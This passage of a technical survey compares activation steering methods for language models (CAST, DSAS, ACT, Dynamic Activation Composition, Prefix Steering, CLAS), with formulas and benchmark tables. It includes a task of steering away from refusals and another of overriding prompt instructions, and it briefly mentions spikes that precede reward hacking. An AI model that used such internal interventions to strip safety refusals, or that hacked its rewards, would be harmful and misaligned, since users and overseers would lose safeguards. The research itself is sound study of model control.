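The form of the test may explain this. In that Llama model the gate opens when the similarity is low, and in Hermes 2 Pro it opens when the cosine is below 0.048, which means an angle of more than about 87 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to a right angle, so this kind of gate can open for any prompt that has little to do with c, harmful or not.

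CAST also has many settings to tune. Lee and colleagues chose α and the layers for the refusal vector by hand, and found the condition layer, θ and the direction of the inequality with a grid search, which tries every combination. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of interventions on activations, still uses the same search for CAST, trying thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.

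### DSAS: a graded decision for each token

A prompt-level switch commits the model to full steering or none for the whole reply. DSAS, which researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona first posted in December 2025, decides again at every token and layer, and its answer can be anything between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use three sets of examples:

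- source examples, which show the unwanted behaviour
- target examples, which show what the model should do instead
- control examples, which steering should leave alone

A demonstration about bananas shows why the control set is separate from the target set. The source set has 32 sentences about bananas, and the target set has 32 refusals. A gate trained on these two sets would learn to distinguish banana facts from refusals, which is little help in deciding whether to steer a sentence about cats. The control set therefore has 32 sentences that resemble the source sentences but are about other subjects. The source and target sets determine the steering, and the source and control sets determine the gate. If the target is already broad, such as non-toxic text in general, target and control examples can come from the same pool.

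At each layer, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average the activations over each example's tokens, compress the averages to five dimensions and fit a logistic regression that separates source from control. Its output for a token with activation h is

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w and b are the fitted weights and offset. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS blends it with the original:

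h′ = (1 − g)h + g T(h)

For a method that adds a vector, T(h) = h + αv, so the blend simplifies to h + gαv. With α = 2, a token with g = 0.05 receives 0.1v and a token with g = 0.9 receives 1.8v. The blend also works with steering methods that do more than add a vector.

The classifier is trained on whole sentences but must score single tokens, because the training data do not mark which words are toxic. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested how well this transfers on 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages. Given one toxic and one non-toxic token from the same comment, the classifier scored the toxic one higher 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On whole comments, it was 76% to 80% accurate. These scores are useful for steering, but a good deal of it still goes to the wrong words.

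If the training examples contain no usable signal, g stays near 0.5 everywhere, and the method becomes fixed steering at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this a safe fallback because it performs no worse than fixed steering, but it also steers harmless text.

### The toxicity experiment

The main test used 32 toxic source sentences, 32 non-toxic targets and 32 non-toxic controls. The models were Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Each steered model continued a separate set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations over four random seeds.

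Stronger steering usually lowers toxicity but also reduces capability more, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength of each method and plotted toxicity against capability loss. Adding DSAS improved the trade-off along the curve for both CAA and ITI (inference-time intervention, which pushes activations across a classifier's boundary). They also compared the lowest toxicity that each method could reach while raising perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3% of its original value. The table gives these toxicities in per cent. LinEAS is a method that learns how to rescale and shift each entry of the activation.

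| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA + DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine pairings of steering method and model. With CAA on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it cut toxicity from 14.2% to 9.8%.

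The ranking of the three rival methods, CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer, depends on the model. CAST was the best in the larger Qwen and by far the worst in Gemma. MERA, which makes the smallest shift that satisfies a probe, was the best in Gemma, where it did about as well as plain CAA. AlphaSteer and CAST did almost equally well in the smaller Qwen, but AlphaSteer came last in the larger one. CAA with DSAS beat all three rivals in every model, but in the larger Qwen, CAST did better than DSAS combined with either ITI or LinEAS.

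These comparisons also don't separate the quality of the gate from the quality of the steering method it controls. MERA steers along a probe's direction, much as ITI does, so its closest counterpart is ITI with DSAS. The gap between ITI with DSAS and MERA is 1.4 points in each model, much smaller than the 5.5 points between CAA with DSAS and MERA in the larger Qwen.

CAST's settings may also have hurt its results. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues searched thresholds only up to 0.05 and selected 0.049 for the smaller Qwen, close to that limit. Lee and colleagues had needed thresholds up to 0.6 in one of their models. In Gemma, the selected gate rarely opened, so raising α had little effect. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that is meant to turn harmful activations towards refusal and leave benign ones unchanged. In models of this size the matrix has millions of entries, and 32 examples per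 set are very few for fitting it.

The budget also doesn't check whether the replies to toxic prompts make sense. It only limits the damage to Wikipedia text and exam questions, where the gate should mostly stay closed. A low toxicity score doesn't show that the replies make sense either. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied CAA to the output of the feed-forward part in the smaller Qwen, toxicity fell to zero, but perplexity rose above 100 and the MMLU score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. This happened with and without DSAS, so the gate did not make up for steering in a bad place. The main experiment steered at the output of the attention part, which worked much better.

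In the banana demonstration, DSAS protected an unrelated prompt, but the output on the steered prompt was barely readable. After "Once upon a time", plain CAA led the model into a passage about programming, while CAA with DSAS at twice the strength produced a story about an old man and his children. When the prompt was a word problem about a monkey eating bananas, the model with DSAS avoided the fruit by writing "He lives in the file", followed by more nonsense.

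### A re-test on 11 tasks

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) used DSAS as one of the baselines for CLAS, their method for learning the strength, in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. They tested four models on 11 tasks with 50 test prompts each, and built the steering vectors in three ways. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for each kind of vector, with DSAS first and fixed steering second. The recursive feature machine is a more flexible classifier than logistic regression.

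| Model | Recursive feature machine | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.7 / 65.1 | 64.6 / 66.3 | 67.7 / 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6 / 74.4 | 76.3 / 76.3 | 73.7 / 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4 / 73.8 | 75.3 / 74.3 | 73.8 / 75.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 / 51.3 | 50.4 / 55.1 | 48.1 / 46.8 |

DSAS scored higher in five of the twelve comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. On average it scored 0.4 points lower, which is too small a difference to matter with so few prompts.

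Hsu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a single α multiplies the gates at every layer, so the strength can't adapt to the different lengths of activations at different layers. But fixed steering had the same limitation in their test, so this better explains why both methods fell short than why they tied. The second explanation, which fits the tie better, is that the gate learns to detect when steering is needed, which is different from learning the best strength to use.

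Most of the tasks require a new behaviour on every test prompt, such as translating an English quotation into Chinese and French without being told to, or solving a programming problem in C++. A perfect gate would output g = 1 on all of these prompts, which would make DSAS the same as fixed steering.

The prompts in the toxicity experiment were also chosen because they needed steering, but a gate helped there because the experiment limited how much steering could damage ordinary text. At α = 1, DSAS left toxicity slightly higher than fixed steering did, because g is never above 1. But it did so little damage to ordinary text that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues could raise α well beyond the point where fixed steering would have exceeded the limit. Hsu and colleagues set no limit on side effects. They scored DSAS only on the task it was steering towards and left it out of their separate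 test of damage to other tasks, so any reduction in side effects gave it no advantage.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. DSAS is useful for suppressing a trait that appears in some inputs while the model handles the others normally, but it offers little when every input should show the new behaviour. It also can't correct an input with negative steerability, because a gate between 0 and 1 can weaken a push in the wrong direction but not reverse it. The toxicity scores are averages, so they don't show how often steering pushed in the wrong direction.

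### Strength, accuracy threshold and control examples

DSAS still needs a sweep for the global strength α. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10, and Hsu and colleagues tried 40 values for each task. The best α is usually above 1 because the vector is fitted to averages over whole sentences, which vary less than single tokens, so it is too short for the tokens that need moving. In Gemma, the tokens that the gate rated as clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic were 2.84 times as far apart as the averages of the source and target sentences. This ratio is a sensible starting value for α.

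DSAS leaves out layers whose classifiers fall below an accuracy threshold. In the toxicity experiment the best threshold was 0, so every layer was included, whereas the banana demonstration used 75%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found a way to avoid choosing this threshold. They multiply each layer's gate by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples held out from its training. A layer whose classifier is at chance level gets a weight of 0, 75% accuracy gives 0.5, and perfect accuracy gives 1. In a toxicity test and an image-generation test, this weighting achieved the same trade-offs as the hand-picked thresholds, although it needed a larger α.

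No formula can choose the control examples, which define what counts as ordinary text. Fitting a classifier to 32 everyday sentences doesn't teach it how to treat source code or maths. CAST's refusals of maths problems show how badly a gate can fail outside its training data. The MMLU limit in the toxicity experiment gives some protection, but only for text that resembles exam questions. The control set therefore needs to include the kinds of text the model will process in use.

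Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use a different kind of gate, which weakens the steering the further a prompt's activation is from its nearest neighbours among the examples of unwanted behaviour. They added this gate to CAA and three other methods in Llama 3.1 8B, all fitted to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. With the gate, accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU stayed close to that of the unsteered model, but the combined score for truthful and informative answers was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than without it.

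That default suits truthfulness, where leaving an unfamiliar question unsteered does little harm. For refusal, the risk is that a harmful request in an unfamiliar style may lie far from every training example and so receive no steering.

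## Setting strength by its effect on the output, and stopping early

Gates and projection rules set the strength from the activation, without measuring how steering changes the output. Another approach is to steer, measure how much the next-token probabilities change, and set α from that. This requires knowing how the probabilities should change as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked this out for a simplified language model and then tested the predictions on real ones.

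### How the output changes with strength

The simplified model has one freely adjustable activation for each context and a matrix that maps this activation to a logit for every token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that a context contains tokens from only one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference between mean activations.

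Under these assumptions, steering has a simple form. Give each token z a score M(z), which is its average log-probability after contexts with the target concept minus its average after contexts without it. If p(z) is the token's probability before steering, its probability afterwards is proportional to

p(z) · e^(αM(z))

Suppose we steer towards joy and the model can choose between "joyful" (M = 2), "pleasant" (M = 1) and "table" (M = 0).

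| Strength | "joyful" | "pleasant" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| α = 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| α = 2 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

As α increases, the probability of "pleasant" rises at first, then falls as "joyful" takes a larger share. Most tokens follow this pattern, and only those with the highest M keep rising. The α at which a token peaks depends on the prompt, which is the theoretical reason for adapting α to each prompt. "Pleasant" peaks at α ≈ 0.9 here, but would peak at α ≈ 0.14 if the prompt made the starting probabilities 30%, 30% and 40%.

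The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, which rises with α and then levels off. The damage follows a different curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it with cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the token that actually comes next), so lower is better. For small α,

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would naturally produce, averaged over contexts. Because the formula has no linear term in α, its value is close to zero when α is small and quadruples when α doubles.

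At very large α, the output stops depending on the prompt. Steering turns the final activation into h + αv + R, where R is everything that later layers add in response. R stays bounded because each layer rescales its input to a standard size. The model also rescales the final activation before computing the logits, so as α grows, h and R become negligible compared with αv, and the next-token probabilities depend only on v. With a vector for "evil" at α = 200, the most likely tokens included "horrifying" and "destruction".

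Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large strengths. The concept's frequency in sampled answers mostly followed the S-shape. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark sometimes became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

They draw a two-step recipe from these results. The first step is to find the largest safe strength, beyond which probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output stops depending on the prompt. The second is to search below it for the strength that makes the concept most present in the output while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set limit. This still requires a sweep, though over a much smaller range, and someone has to choose the limit.

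Cross-entropy is also a weak measure of how well the text reads. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) cites several studies that found likelihood and perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) unreliable for this purpose, so it is worth grading some samples as well.

The maximum safe strength also depends on which tokens receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports a maximum of 50 for a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token or only the output. The maximum was 5 for steering every prompt token and 3 for steering all tokens.

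### Measuring the change at one token

The usual measure of how far steering has moved a set of next-token probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the probability of token t without steering and Q(t) its probability with steering,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

Suppose a model is about to answer an English question and we steer it towards Italian. Without steering, it gives a probability of 90% to "Two" and 10% to "Due", the Italian for "two". Steering swaps these probabilities, so the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. Several words later, the answer is already in Italian, and the model gives 95% to an Italian token without steering and 98% with it, so the divergence is only 0.02.

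In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the unsteered probabilities match the data exactly, so the average KL divergence over contexts equals the rise in cross-entropy. Limiting KL therefore limits how much steering can worsen the prediction of a single token.

KL does not show whether a change is in the right direction. If two answers start at 50% each, steering them to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.51, and so does steering them to 10% and 90%. A rule based on KL alone therefore can't detect when steering backfires on an input.

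### Dynamic Activation Composition

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) first tested simple schedules for steering Mistral 7B on language, safety and formality. They built a separate vector for each position in the answer and added it to the outputs of the attention heads.

Steering only the first token mostly failed to change the language. When asked to name two types of desert biome, the model began its answer with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued as if it were the English word, producing "Due to the arid climate". Steering the first token more strongly did produce French and Spanish answers to the same question. Steering every token at a constant strength worked better, but at α = 4 it produced nonsense made of Italian words. Reducing the strength steadily to zero kept most of the steering effect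 and degraded the text less, although the best starting strength still varied between properties.

Dynamic Activation Composition removes the need to choose that strength for each property. For every new token, it works as follows:

1. Run the model without steering, then run it again with α = 2.
2. From each run, keep the most likely tokens that together make up a share p_top of the probability. Pool the two sets and recompute both sets of probabilities over this pool.
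3. Compute the KL divergence from the unsteered probabilities to the steered ones.
4. Use the divergence itself as α, with a cap of 2.

In the example above, α would be 1.76 for the first word and 0.02 once the answer is in Italian. If steering raised the probability of "Due" from 1% to 99%, the divergence would be 4.5 and the cap would reduce α to 2.

An ordinary model needs one forward pass per token. This rule needs a second pass at α = 2 to measure the divergence, then another at the chosen α to produce the token. Each additional property needs its own test pass.

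Scalena and colleagues steered a model toward a target language and either unsafe or informal answers at the same time. In most cases their rule balanced control and fluency better than first-token, constant or steadily decreasing steering. The strength generally fell sharply after the first few tokens, once the answer contained a few words of the new language or had begun to comply with the unsafe request. They tested only one model, and their sample outputs favor the rule less consistently than the averages do. For example, on the desert question in Chinese, the rule raised perplexity by 18 over a baseline prompted with examples, while constant steering at α = 2 raised it by 6.

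The rule has its own settings, including p_top. The main experiments used a p_top of 0.4, although 0.5 was the best value across all tasks. At 0.95, the answer that should have been in French stayed in English. There is also no reason for a divergence of 1 to give a strength of 1, since the right α depends on the vector's length and the layer. If the test at α = 2 ruins the sentence, the divergence is large, so the rule sets a high strength, limited only by the cap.

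### Keeping the divergence under a limit

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, use KL to restrain steering. They try a fixed set of strengths and keep the largest one that satisfies

KL(P‖P_α) ≤ ε

where P_α is the set of next-token probabilities at strength α. If strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave divergences of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9, a limit of 0.3 would select 1.

Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as a simplified version of Dynamic Activation Composition, but the two rules respond to a large KL divergence in opposite ways. Scalena and colleagues steer more because they take it as a sign that the behaviour is still missing, while Zhao and colleagues steer less because they take it as a sign of disruption. Either reading can be right, and KL divergence alone isn't enough to determine which.

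Zhao and colleagues use a vector built from similar past tasks to steer agents that carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. Finding the strength takes about 130 milliseconds before the model starts writing, and the steering then adds no measurable delay. In Qwen3-8B, their method raised the average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, while CAA lowered it to 22.8. The two methods use different vectors as well as different strengths, so the gain can't be attributed to the KL limit.

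A limit on the divergence at one token also does little to limit the divergence of a long answer. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) states that the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Even a rule that limited the divergence at every token to 0.05 would allow a total of 25 over 500 tokens.

### ACT: strength from a probe

Adaptive activation steering (ACT) avoids the extra forward passes by going back to the activation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, train a probe to estimate the probability p that an activation comes from a truthful answer. They then set

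strength = A(1 − p + β)

With A = 12 and β = 0, a token with p = 0.9 gets a strength of 1.2 and a token with p = 0.2 gets 9.6. The probe works much like the classifier in DSAS. Running the probe added about 2% to the time taken to answer the TruthfulQA questions.

ACT also clusters the training questions and gives each cluster its own probes and vectors. An ablation on LLaMA-7B separates the effects of the two ideas, using the combined score for truthful and informative answers.

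| Setting | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 27.6% | 40.4% |
| Adaptive strength | 29.7% | 42.3% |

The unsteered model scored 23.1%. Adapting the strength added about two points in either case, while using several vectors added almost 13. The full method, ACT, also disturbed the output no more than fixed steering with one vector, with an average KL divergence of 0.24 compared with 0.27. Most of the improvement therefore came from steering in better directions.

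The automatic grader probably overstates the gain. By its scores, steering raised the share of true answers from 24% to 58%, while human experts found a rise from 23% to 48%. The title calls ACT "tuning-free" because the language model needs no finetuning, but Wang and colleagues still had to choose A, β, the number of clusters and the number of attention heads to steer.

### Fading out on a schedule

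If most of the steering is needed in the first few tokens, a simpler option is to reduce the strength on a fixed schedule without measuring anything. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how repetition and loss of fluency can build up when steering continues over many tokens, and reducing the strength may also avoid some of this.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran into this problem when steering Gemma models towards step-by-step reasoning in maths. Constant steering produced outputs such as "Since Since Since". Xie instead used

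αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts the generated tokens from zero, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. The starting strengths were very high, at 400 or 600, but fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. For instructions about format or language, Xie set k to 0, which is constant steering. The schedule replaces one strength with three numbers, and the right ones depend on the task.

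Decay schedules can differ greatly. The table shows the share of the starting strength that remains at several points, where t = 0 is the first steered token.

| Schedule | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 50 | t = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear, reaching zero at t = 128 | 99% | 96% | 61% | 0% |
| Exponential, e^(−t/128) | 99% | 96% | 68% | 37% |
| Xie's formula with ω = 1 and k = 3 | 12.5% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
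| Five tokens, then stop | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Prefix Steering: one or five tokens

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested a simple schedule called Prefix Steering, which adds the vector at the last token of the prompt, continues for a set number of tokens and then stops. They compared one-token and five-token prefixes against steering throughout the answer, prompting, and no steering.

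The experiments used Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three of the five tasks were about refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. In the other two, the model had to solve a maths problem and give its final answer either in a box or as plain text. The experiments tested both ordinary addition and COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

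For each model and task, they used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength. They tried nine evenly spaced layers and four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation vector. They kept the combination that gave the most control while retaining at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability measure. This measure was the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks, and accuracy on the maths problems for the other two.

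Steering only a short prefix often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more capability. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. In OLMo 3 7B, longer prefixes gave slightly more control but reduced capability further. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over refusal and plain-text answers.

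A stronger push can partly make up for a shorter prefix. Zhu and Zhu show that, within one attention head, a push at a single token has roughly the same effect as weaker pushes at several tokens if its strength is

β* = λ · (total attention on the steered tokens) / (attention on the single token)

where λ is the strength at each of the several tokens. If the head attends equally to five tokens, each with a strength of 0.1, then β* is 0.5. This matches the output of one attention head and doesn't identify the best strength for controlling behaviour.

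The coarse grid makes the comparison with full steering less certain. Each strength is ten times the one before, so if full steering works best at 0.3, the search can only choose 0.1 or 1. The 80% floor is also generous, since it lets a model that scored 50% drop to 40%. It was applied only to the examples used for tuning.

It isn't clear how such a brief push has a lasting effect. Later tokens may attend to the altered activation, or the first few words may set the direction for the rest. *VERS* (2026), which steers a reasoning model at paragraph breaks to reduce expressions of doubt, offers some evidence for the second explanation. It ran 789 answers through the model with and without the edits, keeping the text the same. Excluding tokens immediately after an edit, 99.1% had probabilities within about 20% of their unedited values, so the edits had little effect on later tokens when the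 text was fixed.

That explanation fits refusal, where saying "Sorry" largely commits the model to refusing, but it fits answer formatting less well, because the format appears only after the model has worked through the problem.

### Comparison with adaptive schedules

Zhu and Zhu also compared one- and five-token prefixes with five other schedules in OLMo 3 7B: constant strength, linear decay, exponential decay, Dynamic Activation Composition and ACT's strength rule. The prefixes were competitive on all five tasks. Five tokens gave more control than one but generally preserved less capability. The other schedules gave more control in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

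This is a useful check on the adaptive rules, but it doesn't test each at its best. Zhu and Zhu kept the constants from the original papers, a cap of 2 for Dynamic Activation Composition and A = 12 for ACT, which were chosen for other models and for vectors added to attention heads. ACT also had to use a single vector, without the clusters that had produced most of its gain. The exponential schedule decayed slowly, with 96% of the starting strength left after five tokens, so the results give little evidence about a fast decay like Xie's.

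Even so, these results mean that a more complicated rule has to beat stopping after five tokens, not just constant steering. The extra forward passes of Dynamic Activation Composition are hard to justify for behaviours that the opening words settle, such as refusal. The strengths it chooses fall close to zero after a few tokens, but it keeps running the extra passes until the end of the answer. It makes more sense to run a KL test once per prompt, as Zhao and colleagues do, or while choosing a strength in advance.

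Adapting at every token is more likely to be worthwhile when the need for steering arises partway through generation. For example, steering only a prefix would end long before the spikes that precede reward hacking, whereas a projection cap can respond when they occur and needs no extra pass. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also found that prompting affects some tokens strongly and others barely at all, which favours learning a coefficient for each token over using a smooth decay.

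Steering only a short prefix of the answer does not protect against a vector that shifts the output in the wrong direction for a particular prompt, because one wrong push at the start may be enough to determine the whole answer.

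## Learning the strength at every layer and token: CLAS

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), which Hsu and colleagues published in April 2026, uses examples of the desired output to learn a separate formula for the steering strength at each layer, and applies it to every token. Projection rules, gates and KL tests all use hand-designed formulas instead.

### A coefficient computed from the activation

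At each layer, CLAS has a fixed steering direction d of length 1, a learned sensing vector w and a learned offset b. It changes a token's activation h to

h′ = h + (w · h + b) d

The expression in brackets is the steering strength. If w were zero, this would be ordinary steering with a constant strength b at that layer.

For example, let d = (1, 0), w = (0, 2) and b = −1. A token at (3, 1) gets a strength of 2 − 1 = 1 and moves to (4, 1). A token at (3, −1) gets −2 − 1 = −3 and moves to (0, −1). Both tokens have a projection of 3 on the steering direction, so a floor or the mirror rule would treat them alike. CLAS can distinguish them because its strength here depends on the second coordinate. It can also push the second token backwards, which a DSAS gate can't do.

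To train w and b, Hsu and colleagues take prompts that don't ask for a behaviour and pair each one with a completion that shows it. They start with w and b at zero, which leaves the model unsteered, and adjust them to make each token of the completions more probable. The language model and d stay frozen. They train on ten pairs and use another ten to decide when to stop. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, they fit 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 numbers. CLAS steers after every layer, so nobody has to choose a layer.

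Hsu and colleagues tested the change of sign by having the model write JSON, a structured text format. The model had to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy, each in its own field. Steering had to make the first version negative in tone and the second positive, without changing the copy or breaking the format. Two similar tasks used simple versus complex vocabulary and wordy text versus summaries. Using one direction per layer, CLAS scored well on both edited fields in all four models and copied the document almost perfectly. No fixed strength could do this, because one edited field needs a positive strength and the other a negative one. Many fixed strengths that worked on ordinary text also broke the format.

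### Results on eleven tasks

The main comparison used the same 11 tasks, four models and 50 test prompts per task as the DSAS re-test. CLAS and fixed steering used the same steering directions, which came from a recursive feature machine. Fixed steering used one strength for all layers, chosen by a sweep over 20 values.

| Model | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, CLAS | Tuning time, fixed | Tuning time, CLAS |
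|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 3,623 s | 168 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 10,604 s | 218 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 3,910 s | 195 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 2,130 s | 68 s |

CLAS also beat fixed steering in every model when the directions came from logistic regression or a difference of means, whereas DSAS had roughly tied with fixed steering. The smallest gain was 1.6 points, for difference-of-means vectors in Llama 3.1 8B.

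The sweep is slow because the model has to write an answer of up to 1,024 tokens for every prompt at every strength, while CLAS only processes existing completions. The times don't include producing those completions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for five of the tasks. The sweep doesn't need completions written in advance, but it does need a grader.

When Hsu and colleagues trained one constant strength per layer on the same completions, Qwen's accuracy was 54.3%, below the 65.1% from the sweep. Letting the strength depend on the activation raised it to 86.5%, so having a different strength at each layer doesn't explain the gain.

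The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step maths and from 43% to 65% on translation into Chinese and French. It barely changed on rewriting negative film reviews as positive ones (86% to 88%), and it fell from 82% to 77% on answering in elaborate vocabulary. Translation accuracy rose in the three larger models but fell from 21% to 8% in the smallest.

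The maths prompts included an instruction to give only the final answer, which steering had to override. Qwen scored 32% on these prompts without steering and 90% when prompted to reason instead. CLAS reached 88%, so it mostly restored an ability that the instruction had suppressed. Another task required the model to ignore an instruction to repeat its answer. Fixed steering scored 10% on that task in Qwen, while CLAS scored 96%. These two tasks account for about 13 of the 21 points by which CLAS led in Qwen.

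### Comparison with LoRA and ReFT

Someone with ten example completions could also use them for fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. In the simplest case, rank 1, the correction consists of two vectors, a and r. For an input z, it adds (a · z) r to the matrix's output.

ReFT (representation finetuning) trains a correction to the activation instead. The rank-1 version that Hsu and colleagues tested adds (w · h + b) r, which has the same form as CLAS. ReFT trains r along with w and b, while CLAS uses a direction found beforehand.

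The table gives average accuracy in per cent on ten tasks. It leaves out a task about removing refusals, on which both fine-tuning methods failed.

| Model | Fixed steering | CLAS | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 62.4 |

CLAS did best in three models, though its lead over LoRA in Llama 3.1 8B was negligible. On the same ten tasks, simply asking Qwen for the behaviour averaged 86.8%, about the same as CLAS.

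CLAS also used data that LoRA and ReFT did not. Besides the ten completions, it used up to 200 labelled prompts to find its directions. Labels take much less work to produce than completions, so the advantage may be fair in practice, but it makes the learning methods harder to compare.

With 100 completions, CLAS lost most of its lead. Over all 11 tasks, LoRA came within about a point of CLAS in Qwen and the largest Llama, and beat it by 4.5 and 7 points in the other two models. With 450 completions, CLAS led again in three models, partly because LoRA's accuracy had fallen in all four. More data should not normally lower accuracy, so the training settings, which were the same for every dataset size, probably didn't suit LoRA.

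Adapting the strength did not reliably reduce the loss of capability. When Hsu and colleagues steered the largest Llama towards refusing toxic requests, its average accuracy over the 11 tasks fell by 30 points with CLAS, 8 with fixed steering, 34 with LoRA and 55 with ReFT. When they steered towards step-by-step maths, CLAS did less damage than fixed steering in all four models. Ten training pairs can't represent all the ordinary text that steering should not change, and DSAS has the same problem with its control examples.

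### Random directions

Hsu and colleagues then replaced the steering direction at every layer with a random one and trained the sensing vectors as before. Accuracy in Qwen was 72.4%, higher than the 65.1% of fixed steering with the real direction. In the Llama models it was 65.6%, 63.1% and 46.5%, below fixed steering each time. With a fixed strength, random directions scored only 25% to 36% in the three larger models. CLAS still reached 64.0% in Qwen when it changed just one entry of the activation at each layer.

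The results differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table shows how many points each method added to the unsteered model's accuracy, averaged over the four models.

| Task | Fixed strength, real direction | CLAS, real direction | CLAS, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not repeating the answer | 54 | 89 | 90 |
| Step-by-step maths | 18 | 52 | 50 |
| Chinese and French translation | 26 | 47 | 56 |
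| Correct answers despite a request for wrong ones | 36 | 57 | 56 |
| Programming in C++ | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| First-person summaries | 24 | 33 | 6 |
| Following instructions without the usual chat format | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| Positive film reviews | 75 | 77 | 37 |
| Elaborate vocabulary | 75 | 70 | 7 |

In the first four rows, CLAS gains the most over fixed steering, and a random direction works about as well as the real one. In the last three rows, the direction matters a lot, but learning the strength adds little or nothing. Only the summaries benefit noticeably from both the real direction and the learned strength.

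A random direction can work because later layers take the whole activation as input, so steering in almost any direction changes the output somewhat. Training can use that effect by learning how strongly to steer at each token and layer. This is probably easiest when the model can already do the task and only needs a trigger, as with writing out its reasoning or switching to C++. Elaborate vocabulary may be harder to produce with a random direction because it has to continue through the whole answer.

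### Steering a concept or fine-tuning the model

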